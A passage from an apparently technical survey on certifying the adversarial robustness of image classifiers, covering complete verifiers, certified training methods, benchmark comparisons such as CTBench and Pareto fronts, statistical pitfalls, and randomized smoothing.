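Setting a = 0 forces z to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces z to equal ẑ. At ε = 2 the example has two unstable units, so there are four on-off combinations. One combination is impossible, because x can't be positive while x + 1 is negative. The smallest margins in the other three are 0.1, 0.1 and 1.1. All three are positive, so the input is robust.

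To avoid listing every combination, a solver first lets each a take fractional values, which gives −0.4 here, and then fixes the variables one at a time. In the worst case, it must still check 2^k combinations for k unstable units. Li and colleagues report that this approach could handle medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained to make verification easier, but that ordinarily trained networks were hard to verify even on MNIST. α,β-CROWN, a widely used complete verifier, still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, with α-CROWN supplying the limits l and u.

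### Branch and bound

Branch and bound first computes a bound with a fast incomplete method such as α-CROWN. If the bound is positive, the proof is done. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem into two cases, one where the unit's input is at most zero and one where it is at least zero. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds usually tighten. The verifier drops every case it proves, splits the others again, and stops when no case is left or when it finds a counterexample. If it has split every unit in a case, the network is linear there and a linear programme gives the exact minimum.

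For the example at ε = 2, a single split at x = 0 is enough. When x ≤ 0, ReLU(x) is zero and the margin is at least 0.1. When x ≥ 0, both units are on, x cancels out and the margin is exactly 1.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 in both cases, which proves robustness.

A proof that uses looser bounds may need more cases. With IBP in place of α-CROWN, the lower bound is 0.1 for the case from −2 to 0, but 1 − 2 + 0.1 = −0.9 for the case from 0 to 2. Splitting the second interval at x = 1 gives a lower bound of 0.1 on both halves, so the proof takes three cases instead of two. Designers of verifiers face the same tradeoff on a larger scale, because bounds that take less time to compute leave more cases to check.

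The order of splits matters too. Some verifiers estimate how much each split would improve the bound and choose the unit with the largest estimate. α,β-CROWN includes the sign conditions from earlier splits in the bound propagation, which runs on a GPU, and adds further constraints called cutting planes to tighten the bound. In Li and colleagues' survey, whose leaderboard ends in February 2022, the best complete verifiers could decide robustness within minutes for networks of up to about 100,000 units if the networks had been through certified training. Without certified training, the limit was about 10,000 units and six layers.

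The table collects the lower bounds for the example. The last column gives the budgets at which each method proves x = 0 robust.

| Method | Bound at ε = 1 | Bound at ε = 2 | Proves robustness for |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.9 | −1.9 | ε < 0.55 |
| CROWN | 0.1 | −0.9 | ε < 1.1 |
| α-CROWN | 0.1 | −0.4 | ε < 1.2 |
| Linear programme | 0.1 | −0.4 | ε < 1.2 |
| Mixed-integer programme | 0.1 | 0.1 | every ε |
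| Branch and bound with α-CROWN | 0.1 | 0.1 | every ε |

If x = 0 were the only test input, the network's certified accuracy at ε = 2 would be 0% with any of the first four methods and 100% with either of the last two.

### Networks trained for a particular bound

Certified training computes its loss from the lower bound L, so it changes the weights in whatever way raises L. The network may become more robust, or the bound may just become tighter. Weight changes that tighten the bound from one verification method may not tighten the bound from another.

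The example shows how far this can go. The network

$$\nu(x) = 1.1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)\big)$$

gives the same margin as μ for every x. At ε = 2, IBP finds that the inner unit lies in [0, 3], the outer unit's input in [−2, 1] and its output in [0, 1]. The margin is then at least 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, so IBP is now exact. CROWN, with the slope rule above, gives −0.9 for this network. Its lower line for the inner unit drops to −1 at x = −2, which lets the upper limit on the outer unit's input rise to 2. So CROWN gives the better bound for μ and IBP the better bound for ν, although the two networks are equally robust. Training against IBP favours weights like those of ν.

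Li and colleagues saw this on real networks. They trained seven CIFAR-10 architectures in two ways, with PGD and with CROWN-IBP, which combines CROWN and IBP bounds, and ran several verifiers on 100 test images at 8/255. For the largest network trained with CROWN-IBP, the IBP and CROWN verifiers proved 25% to 28% of the images robust, while the other verifiers failed. They concluded that the verification method has to match the training method. But part of the gap may have come from their 60-second limit per image, since they counted timeouts as unproved and some of the other verifiers were much slower.

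Grad-NN and LP-NN, the MNIST networks from the first section, show the same effect. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and colleagues used a linear programming verifier at ε = 0.1 and certified 42% of inputs for Grad-NN and 82% for LP-NN. With a semidefinite verifier, they certified 88% for both. PGD broke at least 10% of the inputs for each network, so both true robust accuracies are between 88% and 90%, and the 40-point gap under linear programming comes almost entirely from the verifier.

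A complete verifier with unlimited time would remove the effect, because it would determine whether each input is robust, however the network was trained. With a time limit, the effect appears as timeouts, since a network with looser bounds needs more splits and the verifier runs out of time on more of its images.

### Running cheap verifiers first

Since one sound proof per image is enough, it makes sense to try the cheap methods first. Maleki and colleagues call this a cascade. Suppose a cheap verifier takes T₁ minutes per input and proves a share p₁ of the inputs, and a slower one takes T₂ minutes. The average time per input is

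$$T_1 + (1 - p_1)\,T_2$$

The semidefinite verifier averaged 329 minutes per input on a six-core processor, because it solves a separate problem for each of up to nine wrong classes. The linear programming verifier took negligible time in comparison. It left 58% of inputs unproved for Grad-NN and 18% for LP-NN, so the cascade averaged 191 minutes per input for Grad-NN and 59 for LP-NN. Certified accuracy was 88% for both networks, but Grad-NN took about three times as long to certify because of the mismatch between its training and the verifier.

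Adding more stages doesn't always save time. Maleki and colleagues also split the semidefinite verifier into three versions with progressively more constraints and ran them on Grad-NN:

| Version | Minutes per input | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 104 | 42% |
| Intermediate | 152 | 88% |
| Full | 329 | 88% |

Running all three versions in sequence took 231 minutes per input, and leaving out the loosest reduced this to 192. The loosest version took 104 minutes but saved only 64 on average, because it let 42% of the inputs skip a 152-minute run. A trial on a small sample of images can provide these figures before the full run.

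A cascade that only attempts proofs sends every non-robust image through all its stages. Most practical pipelines therefore begin with an attack, which takes little compute and quickly finds adversarial examples for many of these images. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and leaves the instance undecided if all three fail. In the 2026 competition, it settled about half as many instances as α,β-CROWN. Kaulen and colleagues used a cascade of IBP, CROWN-IBP and CROWN to score hundreds of candidate networks, and ran α,β-CROWN only on the most promising ones.

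### Timeouts leave an interval

Even the best complete verifiers leave some images undecided. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. All six use the CNN-7 architecture or a wider version of it. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images for each network. In the last column, the lower end of each range is the certified accuracy, and the upper end adds the share of undecided images.

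| Data and ε | Network | Clean | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
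| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper ends assume that the network classifies every undecided image correctly. This is probably true, because a misclassified image is its own counterexample and even a weak attack would find it. If the assumption fails for some images, each upper end falls by their share.

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is 5.76 points higher than the wide network's. The wide network may still be more robust, since its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The true difference could be anywhere from 12.34 points in favour of CNN-7 to 8.57 points in favour of the wide network. If the same share of each network's undecided images were robust, the wide network would be ahead once that share passed about 74%. The intervals also overlap in the other two pairs, so certified accuracy doesn't establish which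 network is more robust in any of the three.

Undecided images are harder than the ones the verifier settled, so there is no reason to expect the same share of them to be robust. It would therefore be a mistake to leave them out of the count, which would give 70.7% for CNN-7 and 70.4% for the wide network, almost a tie. An undecided image that survives an attack may still not be robust.

A longer time limit can only narrow the interval, but it can take much more computing time. The 2,994 timeouts for these six networks already used about 830 hours. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds for one group of CIFAR-10 networks, total verification time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours, with little effect on their comparison of training methods. The effect of a time limit also depends on the hardware, because a faster GPU finishes more cases within the same number of seconds.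 Papers should therefore report the undecided share, the time limit and the hardware alongside certified accuracy.

### Sampling error

On a fixed set of images, certified accuracy is an exact count. It becomes an estimate when someone uses it to predict results on new images, or verifies only a random part of a test set to save time. For a measured share p on n images, the 95% interval is roughly

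$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 66%, this gives ±0.9 points for 10,000 images, ±2.9 for 1,000, ±6.6 for 200 and ±9.3 for 100. The formula is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. For example, the linear programming verifier in the first section certified two of 500 images (0.4%) for CNN-A-Adv. The formula gives a lower limit below zero, while an exact binomial calculation gives a range of about 0.05% to 1.4%.

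Sampling error adds to the uncertainty from timeouts. For CNN-7 at 2/255, extending both ends of the interval by this error widens it from 66.04–72.62% to about 65.1–73.5%. Most of that width comes from timeouts, so more test images would hardly narrow it. With only 200 images, the sampling error would be as large as the undecided share.

The formula also assumes a random sample. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of 60 instances from these six networks that deliberately includes three timeouts for every ten instances. The benchmark is suitable for testing verifiers, but the share of its instances that a verifier proves does not estimate certified accuracy.

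### Paired tests

Comparing two verifiers or two networks on the same images can give a much more precise estimate of their difference than comparing percentages from separate samples. Suppose that on 200 shared images, verifier A proves robustness for 132 (66%) and verifier B for 122 (61%). If these results had come from separate samples of 200, the 95% interval for the difference would be 5 ± 9.4 percentage points, which includes zero, so the data would not show which verifier proves more.

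When verifiers A and B run on the same images, only the images on which they disagree help show which is better. Let b be the number of images that only A proves robust and c the number that only B proves robust. If the verifiers were equally good at proving new images robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test gives the probability that b + c fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c.

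| Only A proves | Only B proves | Difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 5 points | about 1% |
| 40 | 30 | 5 points | about 28% |

The percentages are 66% and 61% in both rows, so they can't be used to tell the two cases apart. In the top row, A is very probably the better prover on images of this kind. In the bottom row, the verifiers succeed on quite different images, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A cascade is more useful in the bottom row, though, because running both verifiers would prove 162 images instead of 132.

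For two sound verifiers on one network, the test matters only for predictions about new images, because the difference in proofs on the images already tested is known exactly. When the methods are nested, such as a relaxation and the same relaxation with more constraints, and both solve their problems fully, the tighter one proves every image the looser one does. The count c of images that only the looser method proves is therefore zero, and the only open question is how many extra proofs the tighter method would find on new images.

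A paired test on proofs compares two networks' certified accuracies, but it can't remove the uncertainty from timeouts. The gap of 5.76 points between CNN-7 and the wide network is far larger than the sampling error, which is about ±1.3 points even without pairing. This gap is strong evidence that α,β-CROWN would certify more new images for CNN-7 under the same time limit, but the wide network could still be more robust. Publishing the verdict for each image (proved, refuted or undecided) lets others run the paired test and later replace the undecided verdicts with answers from a better verifier.

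## Comparing training methods

A paired test can show that one network has a higher certified accuracy than another, but not that its training method is better. A method has a dozen or so hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the weight of each term in the loss, and different settings give very different networks. Any comparison of two methods therefore depends partly on how well each was tuned.

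### Training on a bound

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for two classes and a margin m equals log(1 + e^−m), so a large positive margin brings it close to zero. For robustness, the ideal target is the worst loss anywhere in the ball:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(x, y) = \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y)$$

Computing this exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so practical methods use the two substitutes that *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* sets out. The loss at an image found by an attack, L_adv, can't exceed the worst loss. A verifier's lower bounds on the score differences, put into the cross-entropy, give a loss L_ver that can't fall below it:

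$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}^* \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ver}}$$

Adversarial training minimises L_adv. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at 2/255. It classified 88.67% of clean images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, but their verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds, so they put its certified accuracy at about zero. (Ten images can't establish that. If they were a random sample, the true share could be as high as 31%.)

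Certified training brings L_ver into the loss. Four methods dominate the comparisons:

- IBP minimises κ·L_clean + (1 − κ)·L_ver, where L_clean is the loss on the unaltered image and L_ver comes from interval bounds. During a ramp-up phase, ε grows from zero to its final value while κ falls.
- CROWN-IBP uses the same formula with tighter bounds. Intervals bound the inner layers and CROWN bounds the output. A second weight, β, can shift the loss back towards plain IBP during ramp-up.
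- SABR runs an attack, places a small box of radius τε around the image it found, and computes the IBP loss for that box alone.
- MTL-IBP minimises α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv, again with interval bounds.

The losses of SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer upper bounds on L*, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust on the training image. This doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a sound verifier checks the trained network separately.

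The network μ from the previous section shows how the losses differ. At ε = 2 its smallest margin is 0.1, but IBP guarantees only −1.9. The loss is 0.64 under an attack that finds x = −2 and 2.04 under IBP. SABR with τ = 0.5 computes interval bounds over the box from −2 to 0, where they are exact, and also gives 0.64. With τ = 0.75 the box extends from −2 to 1, the bound drops to −0.9 and the loss rises to 1.24. MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 gives 1.34. The network ν computes the same function with weights that give tighter interval bounds, and its loss is 0.64 in every case. Adversarial training with this attack therefore gives both networks the same loss, while MTL-IBP gives ν a lower loss than μ at every α above zero, and SABR does so once its box is large enough.

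Training with interval bounds, the loosest kind, usually produces better networks than training with tighter bounds. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* attributes this to the smoother, more continuous loss that interval bounds produce.

### One parameter, two accuracies

Lowering α from 1 towards 0 moves MTL-IBP from pure IBP to pure adversarial training, and lowering τ does much the same for SABR. Mao and colleagues plotted the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Clean and certified accuracy rise together at first, so there is no trade-off between them until a certain point. Past that point, clean accuracy keeps rising while certified accuracy falls steeply, because the networks become too hard to verify.

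The position of the peak depends heavily on the perturbation budget. The MTL-IBP networks with the highest certified accuracy in the study by Kaulen and colleagues used α = 0.002 at 2/255 and α = 0.488 at 8/255. With so little weight on the interval bounds at 2/255, the networks need a much stronger verifier. Mao and colleagues certified the same networks with IBP, with CROWN-IBP and with MN-BaB, a complete branch-and-bound verifier:

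| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Trained with IBP | Trained with CROWN-IBP | Trained with SABR | Trained with MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 67.49% | 67.60% | 77.86% | 78.82% |
| Certified by IBP | 54.22% | 49.92% | 12.12% | 0.62% |
| Certified by CROWN-IBP | 54.57% | 54.86% | 44.79% | 23.31% |
| Certified by MN-BaB | 55.99% | 57.11% | 63.61% | 64.41% |
| After attack | 56.10% | 57.28% | 65.56% | 67.69% |

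The ranking by certified accuracy reverses when IBP is the verifier. But the MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy of 64.41% under MN-BaB is higher than the IBP network's 56.10% accuracy under attack, so the newer method produced the more robust network here. The intervals for SABR and MTL-IBP overlap, so they don't establish which network is more robust.

### What CTBench equalised

Before CTBench, papers on certified training usually copied competing methods' results from the original publications, even though the verifiers, time limits and training schedules differed. According to Mao and colleagues, the published results were also the best of three runs with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training.

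One study implemented six certified training methods in a single code library. Every method trained the same seven-layer architecture, CNN-7, with one fixed seed. The same cascade then verified each network, running IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, then MN-BaB, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. The study also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over a batch of images. In some implementations, these statistics changed several times within one training step, so different parts of the loss were computed on slightly different networks.

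Each method was tuned by a grid search over six strengths of the penalty on large network weights, four weights for the robust part of the loss, and a few method-specific choices, such as three values of α per benchmark. The goal was to maximise certified accuracy, with any gain in clean accuracy treated as a bonus. The table compares the results with the figures from the original publications. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

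| Data and ε | Method | Published | CTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
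| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

At ε = 2/255, the older methods gained about three percentage points of certified accuracy, more than the newer ones did. The effect of tuning is hard to separate from that of the corrected code, because the corrections allowed settings that the old code couldn't use. In one case, IBP on MNIST at ε = 0.3, almost all of the gain came from tuning. The old hyperparameters gave 93.18% in the new code, compared with a published 93.10%, and tuning raised this to 93.80%.

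Mao and colleagues conclude that the claimed advantage of recent methods "drops significantly", but their figures support this mainly at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.47 to 0.13 points, and on MNIST at 0.3 it shrank from 0.52 to 0.15. At small budgets, most of the lead remained. It fell from 10.4 to 8.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and from 8.2 to 7.9 on TinyImageNet.

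The remaining leads at 8/255 are too small to mean much. Over three seeds, IBP averaged 34.99% (standard deviation 0.28 points) and MTL-IBP averaged 35.23% (0.18 points). The published figures were 34.97% for IBP and 35.44% for MTL-IBP, so retuning brought almost no improvement at this budget.

In some rows the CTBench network isn't clearly better. CROWN-IBP at 2/255, for example, gained 3.1 points of certified accuracy but lost 3.9 points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues criticise CTBench for tuning each method for a single objective, which often raised certified accuracy but markedly lowered clean accuracy, and didn't show which other combinations of the two the method could reach.

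### Comparing whole fronts

One network dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on at least one. The networks that no other network dominates form the Pareto front. Kaulen and colleagues proposed comparing methods by their fronts and built one for each of the four methods above on each benchmark.

Each front came from three searches with different seeds, and each search trained 100 networks. The first ten networks in each search used random hyperparameters. After that, each new setting was the one that a statistical model of the results so far predicted would most enlarge the area under the front. Kaulen and colleagues tuned 12 to 14 hyperparameters at once, including some that earlier papers had fixed, such as the choice of optimiser. They set minimum accuracies for the search, for example 60% clean and 40% certified on CIFAR-10 at 2/255,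 to avoid wasting trials on networks too inaccurate to be useful.

During the search, Kaulen and colleagues scored all 300 networks per method with the cascade of fast verifiers from the previous section. They then grouped near-identical networks on the resulting front, kept one from each group, and verified those with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives the two ends of each front, again with clean accuracy first.

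| Data and ε | Method | Highest clean | Highest certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 / 54.29 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 / 54.13 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 / 60.03 | 79.90 / 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 / 62.82 | 79.10 / 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 / 28.33 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 / 28.72 | 49.73 / 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 / 28.68 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
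| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 / 32.55 | 51.87 / 35.74 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 / 20.79 | 31.92 / 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 / 23.13 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

At 2/255, the combined front of all four methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR reaches the highest clean accuracies, and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy by 0.12 points. That lead is within the study's noise threshold of half a point, which is how much retraining with another seed can shift a result.

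CROWN-IBP improved the most at this budget. Kaulen and colleagues report a gain of nearly six points in clean accuracy over the best earlier result. The network they compare with the original publication's is 5.3 points higher in clean accuracy and 5.9 points higher in certified accuracy. Their network with the best certified accuracy beats CTBench's by 8.7 points in clean accuracy and 3.8 in certified accuracy. MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP in certified accuracy by 9.3 points in the original publications, 7.3 in CTBench, and 3.7 in Kaulen and colleagues' results.

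The gain may come from hyperparameter tuning. In the CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy, the clean loss still had more than 60% of the weight at the end of ramp-up, whereas CTBench's grid never gave it more than 30%. But tuning may not explain the whole gain, because CTBench used a faster variant of CROWN-IBP that bounds the loss directly, and Kaulen and colleagues dropped that shortcut on CIFAR-10 after finding that it usually gave worse results.

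SABR changed even more on TinyImageNet, gaining 10.0 points of clean accuracy and 7.9 of certified accuracy compared with its CTBench results. Mao and colleagues started from the published box size, τ = 0.4, and their procedure could only increase it. Kaulen and colleagues found their best SABR networks at τ = 0.001 to 0.002. MTL-IBP still has the highest certified accuracy on this benchmark, but its lead over SABR fell from 6.8 points to 1.8, and SABR now has the higher clean accuracy.

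At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do better at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP do better at high certified accuracy. The highest certified accuracy on any of the fronts is 35.74%, less than a percentage point above the 34.97% published for IBP in 2021. Newer methods offer somewhat better clean accuracy at that level, but Kaulen and colleagues are right that progress at this budget has stalled. On MNIST at 0.3, where they verified with a 300-second limit, the methods performed almost equally, and plain IBP had the highest certified accuracy, at 94.00%.

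These fronts show only what the search found. Some of the best settings sit at the edge of the permitted range, such as α = 0.001 for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, so better ones may lie outside it. The fast verifiers used in the search may also have steered it away from networks that only a complete verifier can certify. The rank correlation between the fast verifiers' score and the final score was only 0.33 across the ten MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues fully verified at 2/255.

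The CNN-7 from the previous section, an MTL-IBP network that Ladner and colleagues describe, is also direct evidence of a gap. It has a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, and it dominates every network on all four fronts at that budget.

### Tuning on the test set

Researchers normally choose hyperparameters on a validation set of images kept apart from the training and test data. Kaulen and colleagues found that papers on certified training commonly tune on the test set instead, citing CTBench as an example. They also tuned on the test set in their main study to keep the results comparable, although they call the practice "clearly problematic".

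Some settings do well on a particular set of images by luck. If ten networks are equally robust, their measured certified accuracies will still differ a little, and the network with the highest score will be the luckiest one. On new images, it would on average do no better than the other nine. The more settings people try, the more luck can raise the best score.

To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches using a random fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. For all four methods, the fronts tuned on the test set dominated the validation-tuned ones throughout at 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods work on new images.

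That is probably right, but the experiment can't measure the size of the effect. Setting aside a fifth of the images leaves 40,000 for training instead of 50,000, which would lower accuracy even if nobody had tuned on the test set. Retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000 images before testing would separate the two effects.

The experiment also does not show that earlier rankings were wrong. If every method gains equally from test-set tuning, all the scores are too high but the order is still correct. The order may be wrong when one method gets more tuning than another, as was normal in older papers, where researchers tuned their own method and copied the figures for the rest. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method 300 trials, which removes most of this advantage, although the two newer methods have slightly more hyperparameters to adjust.

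Luck on 10,000 images cannot plausibly explain large gaps, such as the eight points between IBP and MTL-IBP at 2/255. Chance variation in the test images also affects all methods similarly, because the networks tend to succeed and fail on the same images. In CTBench at 2/255, all six networks were certified on 4,311 of the 10,000 test images, compared with about 507 if their successes had been independent. Test-set tuning could easily reverse gaps of a few tenths of a point, such as those at 8/255. The most direct check would be to compare the four validation-tuned fronts with one another.

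### The cost of a front

The shorter time limit from the previous section, 100 seconds per image instead of 1,000, also reduced verification time for MTL-IBP. Verifying its ten selected networks at 2/255 took 208 hours instead of 1,311, and essentially the same networks remained on the front. Kaulen and colleagues describe such savings as more than tenfold, but these figures give a factor of 6.3. Cutting the limit tenfold can reduce the total time by at most a factor of ten, and the reduction is smaller when the verifier settles many images quickly, because those take the same time under either limit.

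On TinyImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was needed to preserve the fronts. This limit reduced the verification time for MTL-IBP from 208 to 119 hours. On both datasets, longer limits slightly raised certified accuracy for most networks but rarely changed which ones were on the front. It therefore makes sense to select networks with a short limit and verify only the final choice with a long one.

Cutting the number of trials is riskier. Fifty trials per search often gave a good approximation, but for CROWN-IBP at 2/255 the area under the front still grew by 2.9% during the last 25 trials. Computing time also differs between methods for the same number of trials. At this budget, 300 trials took 96 hours for IBP and 318 hours for CROWN-IBP.

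### One score or a whole front

There is a good case for reporting a single score. Someone deploying a classifier uses only one network, and readers can compare two numbers more easily than two curves. A Pareto front also requires hundreds of training runs per method, which is more computing than many research groups have. Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge that fair evaluation on this scale could limit the field to groups with large computing clusters.

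When methods are compared by a single score, the choice of score can determine which method ranks first. At 2/255, MTL-IBP leads on certified accuracy alone, with 64.61% against 64.49%. By the sum of clean and certified accuracy, which MTL-IBP's developers used to tune it, the best SABR network that Kaulen and colleagues list scores 146.1 and the best MTL-IBP network 144.4. If a user needs at least 82% clean accuracy, SABR is the only one of the four methods whose front reaches that level. Scoring the whole front still involves a choice. At 8/255, IBP has the largest area under its front when measured with verifiers that need little compute, but MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy.

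To show that one training method is better than another, it is worth the extra computation to measure each method's Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. With only one result per method, readers can't distinguish a better method from a different position on the same trade-off. Groups without enough compute can fix a minimum clean accuracy in advance, tune every method with the same number of trials on a validation set, and report the highest certified accuracy each method reaches while meeting that minimum. This comparison is still fair, but it only shows which method is better at the chosen minimum.

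Baseline tuning matters when judging the newest methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* adds an adversarially trained teacher network and trains the certified network to imitate the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) starts from the MTL-IBP formula and replaces L_adv with a term that measures how far the network's class probabilities on an attacked image differ from the teacher's on the clean one. It reports state-of-the-art certified accuracy on several benchmarks and, in a unified setup, a gain of up to 5.40 points over imitating features. But CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, gained 5.9 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 without any change to its basic idea, so a lead of that size is strong evidence for a new method only if the older one was tuned as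 much.

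## Comparing deterministic, probabilistic and Lipschitz guarantees

All the training methods above rely on a verifier to check the finished network, and verifiers can prove little about networks large enough for ImageNet. Two other families of methods change the classifier so that a guarantee follows from a simple calculation. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, while Lipschitz networks limit how fast the scores can change as the image changes. Both usually certify ℓ2 balls.

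### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing starts from an ordinary network, the base network, which picks a class h(x) for each image x. The smoothed classifier g picks the class that h chooses most often for copies of x with Gaussian noise η:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(h(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. With pixel values between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps. An attack of ℓ2 length 0.5 spread evenly over an ImageNet picture changes each pixel value by a third of a step.

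The noisy copies of x and those of an attacked image x + δ form two overlapping clouds, so the vote shares change gradually as δ grows. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how fast they can change. Suppose h picks the top class for a share p of the noisy copies of x. In the worst case, all the other votes lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the top class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). The share stays above one half as long as r is less than

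$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

So g gives the same answer everywhere within ℓ2 distance R of x. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p and σ alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
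3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula and certify the radius. Otherwise abstain.

If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is 0.001 to the power of 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. If the class's true share were smaller, the probability of all the copies agreeing on it would be less than 0.001. The table gives the radius at σ = 0.25 for this count and three lower ones.

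| Votes for the candidate | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.06 |
| 50,300 | 0.498 | abstain |

Using more copies raises the maximum radius very slowly. At this noise level, certifying a radius of 1.0 takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 1.25 takes about 24 million. With the usual 100,000 copies, certified accuracy drops to zero beyond about 3.8σ. More noise raises the maximum radius but makes the images harder to classify, even for a base network trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 37% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.5.

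### What the vote guarantees

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so someone who deploys the base network alone to save computing time has no guarantee.

Randomized smoothing needs many forward passes because it classifies an image by a vote over noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a class without certifying a radius needs fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. The certificate limits only wrong answers, so an attacker inside the certified radius can still make the classifier abstain much more often by pushing the vote close to a tie.

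The error probability α applies to each certificate separately. At α = 0.001, 500 certificates will include at most 0.5 false ones on average, which hardly affects certified accuracy but may matter for a particular image. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that even this much uncertainty makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes significantly more noisy copies. The second claim is overstated. With unanimous votes, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius. If the number stays at 100,000, the largest radius at σ = 0.25 falls from 0.95 to 0.91. More copies can therefore make α very small, but never zero.

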